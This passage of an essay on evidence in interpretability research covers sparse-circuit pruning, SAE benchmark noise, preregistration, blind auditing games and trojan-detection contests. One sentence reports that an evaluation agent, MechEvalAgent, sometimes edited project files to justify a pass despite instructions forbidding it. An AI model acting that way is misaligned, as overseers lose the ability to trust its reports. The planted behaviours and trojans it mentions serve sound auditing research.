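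He ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these runs produced circuits that put almost no probability on the right pronoun when the characters had the same gender. Someone who ran the pruning once might have got either kind of circuit, and could not have known which from the loss on the original task.

Part of the problem may be the fellow's own change to the method. Gao's team froze deleted nodes at their average activation, while he set them to zero after finding that this usually gave much smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would then have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao's team also checked that the full model did badly when they removed a circuit's nodes, which is some evidence that the model uses the circuit. But they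 acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness.

The fellow faults the pruning algorithm and says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. The results do make the 16-fold figure harder to interpret, because pruning was used to measure both sides of that comparison. The sparse models might keep their advantage under a more faithful method, and the fellow proposed testing this.

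### Explaining weights without choosing a behaviour

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found a way to compare architectures without choosing tasks. They sampled a model's nonzero weights instead of tasks, and examined when each weight matters across text like the model's whole training distribution.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. A language model read the places with the largest changes and wrote up to 100 short rules in Python, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They called this share the recovery. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called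 the resulting share the inverse:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The limit on coverage excluded rules such as "always". The researchers then tested each chosen rule on text that the language model had not seen.

The models were OpenAI's sparse Python model, the fellow's matched sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table shows the percentage of weights that passed on one fresh sample and the percentage that passed reliably across ten.

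| Model | One fresh sample | Reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they share a design and a training text. The sparse one has about twice as many interpretable weights by the looser test and about six times as many by the stricter one. The Python model has no matching dense model here, and some of its lead may come from the regularity of code. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract, gives only the ranges from the looser test, 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter figures would have been more flattering to the sparse models in this case, since they show a wider gap.

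The researchers did not pick a convenient behaviour to study, but they still had to choose how to measure interpretability. Their rules mostly check for particular words or fragments nearby, so they cannot express that a phrase refers to a person or that a string is still open. A weight whose function depends on such context counts as uninterpretable in either kind of model. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, though it never changed the order of the four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

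Their result is more reliable evidence for the sparse design than circuit size, because it does not rely on pruning. It is also more modest, since even in the best model, at least 64% of the sampled weights had no short rule that passed when tested on fresh text.

### Sparse models as somebody else's baseline

Weight-sparse training has also served as the baseline for a competing method, which Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. The method splits each weight matrix of a trained dense model into a product of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a new model from scratch. The researchers trained a weight-sparse model themselves and compared the two approaches on four tasks from public collections that earlier circuit researchers had used.

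The sparse model and the rival method were broadly similar on two tasks, comparing numbers and choosing a pronoun. On the other two, removing the sparse model's supposed circuit barely harmed its performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. The rival method's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

However, the baseline was a less constrained version of the OpenAI design. About 68% of its weights were zero, compared with around 99.9% in the sparsest original models, and Yan and colleagues left out the limit on activations. They used the lower sparsity for a sound reason, to give both models the same number of nonzero weights. But the comparison doesn't show whether a much sparser model would have failed on the same tasks. The baseline may also have been poor at those two tasks, in which case no circuit in it would have been very important.

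Even with the tasks and models fixed, the method of comparison can change the answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one network to predict steps in simple logical proofs, for which they knew the underlying rules. They then tested whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero used the same circuit. The two models' ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule had decided which made the list. Breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

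Gao and colleagues suggest that small sparse models could reveal patterns that also occur in large dense ones, which would make the small models useful even if nobody deploys them. A developer who wanted to show this resemblance could find it or miss it depending on how they broke ties.

### Which sparse autoencoder is best?

Developers also propose competing SAE designs. They change how training penalises active features or how the dictionary is arranged, and show that the new variant scores better than older ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that the field advances through such small comparisons, and that later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so these comparisons rely on indirect measures, which most researchers take from a shared suite called SAEBench.

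A shared suite of measures gives developers less freedom to invent one that suits their own design. In one test of the suite's measures, Chanin scored a single fixed SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. On the steadiest measure, which uses single features to classify texts in 113 data sets, a difference of only 0.004 between two scores was enough to be reliable. On targeted probe perturbation, which switches off the features tied to one category and checks that other categories are unaffected, the necessary difference at one setting was 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

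He then tracked SAEs through training. At some settings, scores on two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. In a harder test, he trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. The differences between variants exceeded the noise on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measure only how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. On several of the others, a different variant ranked first with each seed.

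The measures also disagreed with each other. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.44 for very different SAEs but 0.08, or almost no agreement, for the similar variants. If six measures ranked four equally good variants independently, each variant would have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of coming first on at least one measure, which its developers could then report.

In his last test, Chanin made artificial activations from 16,384 known features so he could compare each score with the truth. Scores for classifying with a few features tracked the quality of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reasonably well. Scores for targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting barely correlated with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

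Chanin is one of SAEBench's creators, so this is another case of a developer reporting problems with his own work. He also helped to create the artificial data, and those results apply to real models only to the extent that real activations resemble it. The training tests used a single language model, Gemma-2-2b. He did not recheck any published variant, so some of the claimed improvements may well be real. A developer who ran this suite once on several similar SAEs would often have picked a winner by luck, even without choosing among the measures. Large differences between designs are easier to trust, since the best classification measure did distinguish very different SAEs.

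### An earlier case: Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) show what can happen when a design's first tasks closely match its structure. In a standard network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each neuron applies the same fixed curve to the total. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed giving each connection its own learned curve and letting the neurons simply add:

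y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

A person can plot each curve in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) and may recognise it. Researchers trained a KAN on data generated from the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²), pruned it to three curves, identified these as a sine, a square and an exponential, and recovered the formula from them.

This works well because the formula is itself made of one-variable curves and addition. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they built their first five test functions because they knew each had a smooth KAN form. They then tested 15 special functions from mathematics and physics for which they knew of no such form, and KANs again beat ordinary networks of the same size. They limited their claims of better accuracy and interpretability to small scientific problems, but also called KANs promising alternatives to ordinary networks in general.

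Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) tested the broader idea within three months in *KAN or MLP*. They compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of the eight formula tasks taken from the original paper. With equal computation, the two were roughly level on these tasks. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. When they were given the same kind of flexible curve that KANs use, ordinary networks matched or beat KANs on every formula task, so the advantage seems to have come from the curves and not from where KANs place them.

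Other comparisons are more favorable to KANs. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports that they consistently beat ordinary networks with similar numbers of parameters on tabular data, though they needed more computation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) concludes that any advantage over a well-designed ordinary network depends strongly on the problem and on design details.

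These comparisons mainly concern accuracy, and a network can be less accurate but easier to interpret. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) looked at both. On two language benchmarks, KANs and ordinary networks differed by less than one point across ten training runs. The paper also measured every learned curve in the small models, instead of showing a few good ones, and found smooth, simple shapes. Such curves are easier to describe, but a reader who recognises one in a language model still has to find out what the units at either end represent, whereas the variables in a formula already have meanings.

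## Can preregistration keep failed attempts in the record?

Developers can drop a failed attempt or an awkward task because nobody else knows it existed. Preregistration lets readers compare the paper with a plan that the researchers deposited earlier, usually on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF). How much this helps depends on how specific the plan is, how early the researchers wrote it and whether anyone can check the date.

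### What a plan for a tool test would fix

The plan has to define the task pool, for example every fault on a company's list on a given day, and a rule for drawing the test tasks from it. A random draw is best because the developers can't influence it. The plan also sets the number of attempts, so if it specifies 20 tasks and the paper reports three, readers know that 17 are missing.

A preregistration should name the baseline and give it the same budget as the tool. It should define what counts as solving a task and how much uplift would support the claim. It should also specify the analysis, including how to treat crashed runs, because these choices can change which method ranks first.

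Developers may forget to preregister the stopping rule, which sets when the test ends. Suppose a tool and a baseline each fix half of all faults, independently of each other. If a team runs both on 20 faults, the tool will lead by six or more about 4% of the time. If the team instead checks the score after every fault and keeps adding faults until the tool leads by six or the total reaches 100, the tool will reach that lead about 40% of the time. The paper could then report every attempt and still mislead readers, because the team stopped when the tool happened to be ahead.

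### A registration for twenty faults

Suppose the team that fixed three of twelve chatbot bugs now wants to know whether its tool helps with debugging in general. In February, it could register this plan:

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI agent fixes more of the chatbot's faults with the SAE tool (version 1.3) than without it. |
| Task pool | Every fault that customers report from 1 March to 31 May and that a tester can reproduce in at least 8 of 10 tries. |
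| Draw | 20 faults, chosen by a published random-number program. The winning numbers of the first national lottery draw in June set its starting point. The team replaces none of them. |
| Attempts | One with the tool and one without it on each fault, 40 in all. A fresh copy of the same agent makes each attempt, with a two-hour limit. After a crash it restarts once, and a second crash counts as a failure. |
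| Baseline | The same agent and time limit, with access to the prompts, the training data and ordinary debugging software. The agent with the tool has all of these too. |
| Fixing a fault | The chatbot answers at least 18 of 20 unseen test prompts correctly, and its score on 500 ordinary customer questions falls by no more than one point. |
| Supporting the claim | The agent fixes at least six more faults with the tool. A lead of one to five is inconclusive, and no lead counts against the claim. |
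| Stopping rule | The test ends after all 40 attempts. Nobody looks at the scores before then. |
| Analysis and report | By 1 September the team publishes a table of all 20 faults with both outcomes, whatever they are. It labels any further analysis as exploratory. |
| Results already seen | The team tried the tool on twelve earlier faults and fixed three. None of the twelve is in the pool. |

The threshold of six keeps the risk of a lucky success to about 4%, but it makes the test insensitive. If the agent fixes 40% of faults without the tool and 60% with it, the team has only about a 31% chance of seeing a lead of six. If the tool raises the rate to 80%, the chance is about 81%. Twenty faults can confirm a large uplift but will usually miss a moderate one, which is why the plan has an inconclusive outcome. Doing this calculation before the test would show a team that it needs more faults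 to detect a moderate uplift.

### Registered reports in psychology

A preregistered study can still go unpublished if the result disappoints its authors or no journal wants it. Registered reports address this by having reviewers judge only the question and methods, before the authors collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.

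Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports may have fewer positive results because of less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for riskier hypotheses, which could explain some of the gap. Preregistration without a promise of publication seems to have less effect. In matched samples of psychology papers, preregistered papers reported positive results about as often as the others, although they tended to have larger sample sizes.

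The figures do not transfer directly to interpretability. In psychology, a positive result is one that supports the tested hypothesis. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that machine-learning researchers often call a result negative when a new method fails to beat the best existing one on a standard benchmark. Developers can avoid that kind of negative result by choosing a weak baseline, even in a registered plan. Many interpretability papers also test no stated hypothesis, so they have no equivalent of the 96%. And much interpretability work appears as a preprint or on a company's website, so no journal is involved that could accept a study before its results are known.

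### Two workshops in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers held a preregistration workshop at NeurIPS in December 2020 and another a year later. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, and reviewers judged the argument and the proposed experiments. The organisers argue in *The pre-registration workshop*, their NeurIPS announcement of the second event, that researchers leave out negative results because the field rewards only positive ones, and that other groups then waste effort repeating the same failures.

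The first workshop's proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. The second volume has three, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*). dblp lists no later workshop in the series. None of the 26 titles mentions interpretability.

The organisers had cited requests to repeat the workshop as a sign of strong interest, so the drop to three papers is surprising. Delay may be part of the reason. PMLR published the first volume seven months after the workshop, and researchers who can run an experiment in an afternoon may not want to wait for reviewers to approve it.

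Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed adapting preregistration to research in which models predict outcomes. They were concerned about decisions that depend on the data and about researchers unintentionally reusing test data. Their blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* concedes that preregistration can't guarantee that test data stay out of training, but suggests that authors who must describe their test data in advance may catch some mistakes.

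### Registered interpretability tests in 2026

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the scores researchers use to judge the labels of SAE features. In one common test, a language model reads a feature's label and short passages with certain words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. On Neuronpedia, a public site that stores such tests, 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature in Chen's main sample had the strongest activation exactly at the centre. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the central word was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing. The site doesn't store the markings, so Chen reconstructed them from its code.

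The flaw would matter most if it changed which features seemed to have good labels, and Chen set a rule for deciding this before the analysis. One commercial model predicted from the label how strongly each word would activate the feature, both in the stored passages and in natural text cut at random points. The verdict would be "harm" if the scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the position of the peak than with the scores on natural text, by a margin that chance would not explain. The correlations were 0.51 with position and 0.73 with the natural-text scores, so the verdict was that ranking harm was "not shown", a less exciting result for a paper about a flaw.

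After seeing this, Chen noticed that 44 of the 49 features scored higher on the stored passages than on natural text. The result is striking, but Chen labels it as added after the registered test and warns that the two sets of passages also differ in length and composition. An appendix gives the outcome of each set of registered tests, and a separate paragraph lists the analyses that Chen had not registered. In the appendix, Chen also discloses registering a test of a current language model but never running it, which readers could not otherwise have known.

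A "not shown" verdict can also mean that the test was too weak. In Chen's trial on artificial rankings, the rule detected harm only once position's weight in the scores reached 0.6, so it could miss a smaller effect. Chen plans to release the registration file when the paper is published, and until then readers must trust the appendix.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets match. The explanation is a simplified copy of the network with a role assigned to each part. The copy's output and weights had to stay very close to the network's. Predicted and measured effects had to correlate above 0.99, both for altering components and for removing them.

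The copy missed the output threshold by a factor of 1.74, which McCann calls a near-miss. It passed the other three thresholds, but McCann explains that it was almost certain to pass them. The copy is built from the network's own weights, so the weights match by construction. The two correlations are near 1 because the method of prediction is mathematically equivalent to the measurement.

The project's original plan specified a different prediction method, which failed badly. Its correlation was negative on three of five networks and at best 0.585. McCann replaced it with the equivalent method, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. The test's threshold never changed, but the switch made it impossible for the explanation to fail.

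McCann acknowledges this and warns readers not to treat these passes as evidence that the explanation is right. The more meaningful test applied predictions from one network to others trained from different random starts. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold, and this failure led to the paper's main idea, that such networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann describes a change to the training method as the project's one deviation from the plan, but the paper also describes replacing the prediction method and building the simplified copy differently than planned. Readers need the plan itself to judge how far a study departed from it, because authors may count deviations differently than readers would.

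### Registrations with a weak date

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether language models answer better when they write out their reasoning first. The plan has been on OSF since 9 May 2026, so its date is easy to check. But by then Kurtulush had already seen the accuracy of one of the three models on two of the five benchmarks. The plan predicted a large gain on one of these, a set of school mathematics problems, and no gain or a loss on the other, a general-knowledge test.

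The study was registered after some results had been seen, but the registration discloses this, and the other 13 combinations of model and benchmark were still unseen. The written reasoning raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by 54 to 68 points. The stronger prediction, that it would lower accuracy on knowledge questions, failed, since accuracy there stayed level or rose by up to 4.6 points. The study also missed a registered target for agreement between two ways of classifying the questions. So the registration kept a failed prediction and a missed target in the record even though it was late. The abstract mentions only that the findings were "pre-registered on OSF", so people who read only the abstract won't learn that some results had been seen first.

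A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the limit on answer length and the code that reads the answers. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026; a different Chen) say they froze the plan for the first of their four studies at 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but only their own private repository recorded the time. They had also changed the set of main tests for one hypothesis twice before the freeze, after a pilot had shown them some relevant rates.

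Xu and Chen disclose both facts and report every main result, including those that went against them. They registered the plan for the fourth study on OSF, which made its date the best documented of the studies. The plan required them to record digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first call of the main test. They failed to do this, so they treated all of that study's results as descriptive rather than confirmatory.

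Even a trustworthy registration date proves less for AI experiments than for psychology experiments, where collecting data can take months. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, gives times for its private registrations and for the results that followed. For one round of tuning, the two are three minutes apart, and for another test, the registration and the results entered the repository together. A team whose experiment takes three minutes could run it, see the result, register a prediction and run it again, and an outside registry would not detect this.

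*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a limitation of preregistration: "The timestamp is a record, not a gate". The project made its plans before getting its results, which were negative, but it never used a program it had designed to block publication without an earlier registration.

Teams can protect themselves by testing on something that does not yet exist when they register. The chatbot team plans to do this by using faults that customers have not reported yet. Xu and Chen mention a similar standard in other work, where researchers confirmed their result on the first eligible model released after their plan.

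### Explore first, then register

Much interpretability work is exploratory, and researchers can't register a prediction about something they haven't thought of. Allowing only registered analyses would have made it harder to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

But a registration need not cover the exploration. Researchers can search freely on one set of data, then fix their claims and test them on another. Lindsey and colleagues did this on a small scale when they settled their labels before intervening on the Dallas prompt. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, did it on a larger scale. The researchers used discovery data to choose which layers to target and carried those choices over unchanged. They froze six plans between 31 August and 15 September, each before they had any held-out results for the model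 concerned.

The thresholds for the later models were based on lessons from the earlier ones. This may have made the later tests easier to pass than if all the thresholds had been fixed at the start, but they were still predictions about data nobody had seen.

Xu and Chen's studies show what the second step can add. In their second study, an automated search found harnesses that raised a model's accuracy by 34 points. When they examined the outputs afterwards, they saw that these harnesses did no detectably better than giving the same answer to every question. They registered this pattern as a hypothesis for the third study and tested it on other models and benchmarks. It did not recur in any of the four confirmatory tests, where the harness beat the constant answer by 14 to 20 points. A similar pattern appeared on another benchmark, but that benchmark was 23 rows short of the registered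 minimum size, so they reported the result as exploratory and drew no verdict from it.

The chatbot team could work the same way. It could experiment with any settings on the 12 old faults, publish what it learned and how many attempts it made, and preregister only its test on the 20 new ones. The main drawback is that the team can't tune the tool on those 20. If it changes the tool after seeing them, it needs new faults for the next test.

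Preregistration also doesn't stop developers from choosing favourable tasks before they register. The chatbot team could limit its pool to faults that a single phrase triggers and follow its plan perfectly. Readers could see that restriction in the public plan and know that the claim doesn't cover other faults, but they might miss a subtler one. Registering the test designs that Nießl and colleagues later swapped would have preserved whatever advantage those designs gave.

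Developers could also register ten tests and write up only the two that worked. The other eight plans would remain visible on a public registry, but someone would have to look for them. In psychology, researchers have often reported unregistered analyses without saying so, and readers find out only when somebody compares the paper with the plan.

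## What changes when outsiders choose the tasks or repeat the test?

Preregistration fixes the developers' choices early, but the developers still make them. An outsider can make some of those choices instead, by supplying the tasks before the test or repeating the test afterwards.

### A secret that works once

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game with four teams, using the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate into recipes. A team in such a game can't pick a behaviour that suits its favourite tool or interpret an ambiguous clue to fit an answer it already knows.

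The people who plant the behaviour still make many choices, and the results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that these choices can unintentionally make the game easy or hard.

Once the model's secret is public, it also becomes impossible for anyone who has read it to take the same test blind. Anthropic's later test of natural language autoencoders on this model was only partly blind, because the developers who chose the layer already knew the answer. Another blind test needs a new model with a new secret, made by someone outside the tool's development team.

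### Contests with hidden answers

In a public contest, the organisers choose the tasks and developers run their own tools, so nobody can blame a poor score on an inexperienced user. That explanation was possible when Nießl and colleagues swapped test designs.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on an image-recognition network with 16 trojans, which are planted faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. Some triggers were patches. A smiley emoji pasted into any picture made the network answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. Others changed the style of the whole picture, for example by giving it the look of jellybeans. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada" in 31% of cases. Stephen Casper, one of the organisers, also wrote the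 2023 essays that judged interpretability by an engineer's standards.

Twelve of the triggers were public, because the organisers had used them in an earlier benchmark. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each one, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best of nine earlier tools, people had picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and one of the new entries did better. But the entrants knew what their pictures were supposed to show, so they could have adjusted their tools until the right object appeared.

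The other four triggers were secret. Entrants apparently knew only the wrong answer each one produced, such as "lawn mower", and had to name the object that caused it, a spoon in that case. Two of the five entries named all four objects, two named three and one named only the spoon, so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Entrants guessed freely rather than choosing from a short list, so a perfect score is unlikely to be luck.

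Both of the perfect entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which an auditor may not have. All four secret triggers were ordinary objects, and Casper and colleagues report that people could already find triggers of this type with existing tools. Style triggers remained hard to find in the public part of the contest, and the secret part did not include any. The organisers call trojans a basic sanity check, because real faults need not resemble them.

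*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second contest, which hid the examples instead of the answers. It was built on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines several language tasks with four models. In the main track, entrants had to find the circuit behind a behaviour. One of the tasks, indirect object identification, is among the most studied in the field. It asks a model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

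Entrants could develop their methods on public examples of every task, then upload their circuits for the organisers to score on private examples. In the indirect-object task, the private examples used names and objects that did not appear in the public ones. This prevented entrants from tuning a method to the test examples, though they could still tune it to the task.

The scores start from a measure of faithfulness:

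f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly a network prefers one answer over another. N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced by activations from a different input, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit with faithfulness f = 1 has the same preference as the full network. Teams submitted circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. Of the two overall scores, one rewards high faithfulness across these sizes, and the other measures the average distance of f from 1, so 0 is perfect.

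Across two tracks, four teams entered ten methods. The best circuit method depended on the score. One method, which traces whole paths through the network, would have looked successful in a paper that covered only GPT-2 Small. On the indirect-object task in that model, its distance from 1 (lower is better) was 0.02, level with the best. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, another small model, its distance was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for a random circuit and 0.01 for the best method.

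Teams could still choose which combinations of language model and task to enter. The results cover 11 combinations, and the team that combined several existing methods entered only three. Arad and colleagues point out that gaps might reflect limited memory or a deadline, so they are not evidence of failure. But readers can see the gaps in the results table, whereas a paper that tests only three combinations doesn't have to mention the other eight.

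The contest was not strictly neutral, because two of its organisers, Arad and Belinkov, co-authored the entry that did especially well on distance from 1. Only one team entered the other track, which asked for the part of a model's activations that represents a given concept. Its two methods beat the baselines on most of the combinations they entered. However, the organisers warn that one method is so flexible that it might find concepts the model doesn't contain, which the contest's score cannot detect.

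SAEs were among the baselines in that track. On questions about the countries, continents and languages of cities, changing SAE features produced the expected answer less often than a method that learns its own directions for each concept. For countries in Llama-3.1, the averages were 50% for SAEs and 58% for the other method.

### Planting tasks, drawing them or swapping them

Different ways of getting tasks from outsiders solve different problems. Planting behaviours in a model gives the test a known answer, and is the only practical way to score an audit for unknown behaviours. It can't give a success rate for real faults, because nobody knows how closely planted behaviours resemble them.

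Drawing tasks at random from a pool gives a success rate for the tasks in that pool. The difficulty is finding the right answers to score against. CHIVE did this, but only for questions that an experiment can settle.

Rival developers can also test their tools on each other's tasks, without a neutral party. Suppose tool A is truly d points better than tool B across the whole pool of tasks, and each team's choice of tasks adds s points to its own tool's lead. Then A leads by d + s on its own team's tasks and by d − s on the rival team's, so d is half the sum of the two leads and s is half their difference. If A leads by 12 points on its own team's tasks and trails by 4 on B's, its true lead is 4 points and each team's choice of tasks added 8.

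This calculation assumes that both teams gained equally from selection. If A's team gained 12 points and B's team gained 4, two equally good tools would produce these same scores. A swap can therefore show that selection happened without showing which tool is better. Adding more rival teams would help, as would drawing tasks at random from all the teams' combined set.

Tasks chosen by outsiders can also be unrealistic, as planted faults often are, or fall outside the tool's purpose, as CHIVE's questions arguably do for natural language autoencoders. Developers can prevent much of the dispute over whether a task is suitable by writing down what their tool is for before they see the tasks. They can also object to a task before the test, which is more convincing than objecting after a bad score.

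Outsiders may also use the tool badly. A contest that developers enter themselves avoids this problem, but the result then reflects their skill as well as the tool. A fuller test would give both groups the same hidden tasks and use the difference between their scores to measure how much the tool depends on that skill.

Contests also attract few entrants, and teams that expect to lose can stay away. One contest had five entries and the other had four teams, so the missing teams could matter a good deal. Organisers can reduce this problem by running existing tools themselves, and both contests compared the entries with earlier methods.

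### What a repeated test can expose

When a paper is already out, outsiders can repeat its test in several ways, which expose different things.

| What the outsider does | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code on their tasks | Missing files, coding errors, numbers that don't match the paper | Favourable tasks, a mistaken interpretation |
| Repeats the test independently on the same tasks | Lucky runs, undisclosed steps, dependence on the authors' skill, rival explanations | Favourable tasks |
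| Repeats the test on new tasks | Favourable tasks, and how far the claim extends | Whether the original result was an error or simply narrow |

None of these recovers the unreported attempts, but a repeat on new tasks makes them less important. If the chatbot team reported only its three successes, an outsider who tried the tool on 20 new faults would get about five fixes on average, and readers could estimate the success rate without learning about the nine failures. The outsider has to draw the new tasks fairly, because picking tasks on which the tool is likely to fail introduces the same bias in the opposite direction.

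The researcher who repeated the weight-sparse experiments used his own code and new tasks, so when his results differed, he had to work out whether the tasks or his other changes were the cause. The cause is easier to find if a researcher first reproduces the original result and then changes one thing at a time, as Nießl and colleagues did.

### Thirty projects under inspection

Even the simplest repeat often fails. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that inspects interpretability research. It runs a project's code and checks whether the project's conclusions match its results. A fresh agent then tries to repeat the study from the plan and code, without seeing the final report. Finally, the system tests the finding on a new model or new data.

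They applied it to 30 projects. People wrote ten of them, including a well-known study of where language models store facts. AI agents produced the other 20, half by replicating published work and half by investigating open questions.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims. The first figure overstates the problem, partly because a project failed a check if it failed in any one of three evaluation runs. One check also penalised repeated code, which the human reviewers often did not consider a fault. Crashes that a research agent fixed in its next step seem to have counted as failures too.

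One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the model's, but the repeat gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. This subset made the result look worse, but an undisclosed subset could just as easily have made it look better. A human-written project on removing concepts from models was missing the code for two sets of reported experiments, and a notebook in another project would not open.

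The worst mismatch between conclusion and evidence came from an agent that replicated the study of indirect objects. The agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported the published circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than retaining none. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. None of the 20 agent-written projects included adequate measures of statistical uncertainty, compared with six of the ten human-written ones.

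MechEvalAgent's test of whether findings generalise is much weaker than its other checks. The agent may try up to three alternative models or data sets, and one working example is enough to pass, so the check favours success stories. A finding that held in only a quarter of new settings would still pass about 58% of the time with three independent tries (1 − 0.75³). The only projects that failed the check were human-written.

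Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects by hand, one person to each project, and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. Versions of the agent that could not run the code agreed with the reviewers only about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full system. This suggests that referees who read only the paper will miss many problems. The agent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

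### Three explanations of one small network

The two sides of the best-documented disagreement in interpretability agreed on much of the evidence, so rerunning the code would not have settled it. They disagreed about networks with a single hidden layer. Each network was given two shuffles of five items and had to predict the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Five items can be shuffled in 120 ways, so researchers can check all 14,400 possible pairs.

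Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every shuffle a in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). To score a possible answer c, the network would then calculate

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every item back where it started, and the score reaches its maximum. Two scores of this kind explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. The team also removed the parts of the network that its explanation treated as noise, and performance did not suffer.

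In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up but reached a different explanation. They propose that each neuron corresponds to a set of shuffles, such as all those that put a particular item in a particular position. The neuron adds a number for the first shuffle to a number for the second, and the sum is zero if the combined shuffle belongs to the set and nonzero otherwise. A nonzero sum therefore rules out every shuffle in the set, and with enough neurons the network can rule out every answer but one. More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed this pattern at least to some degree.

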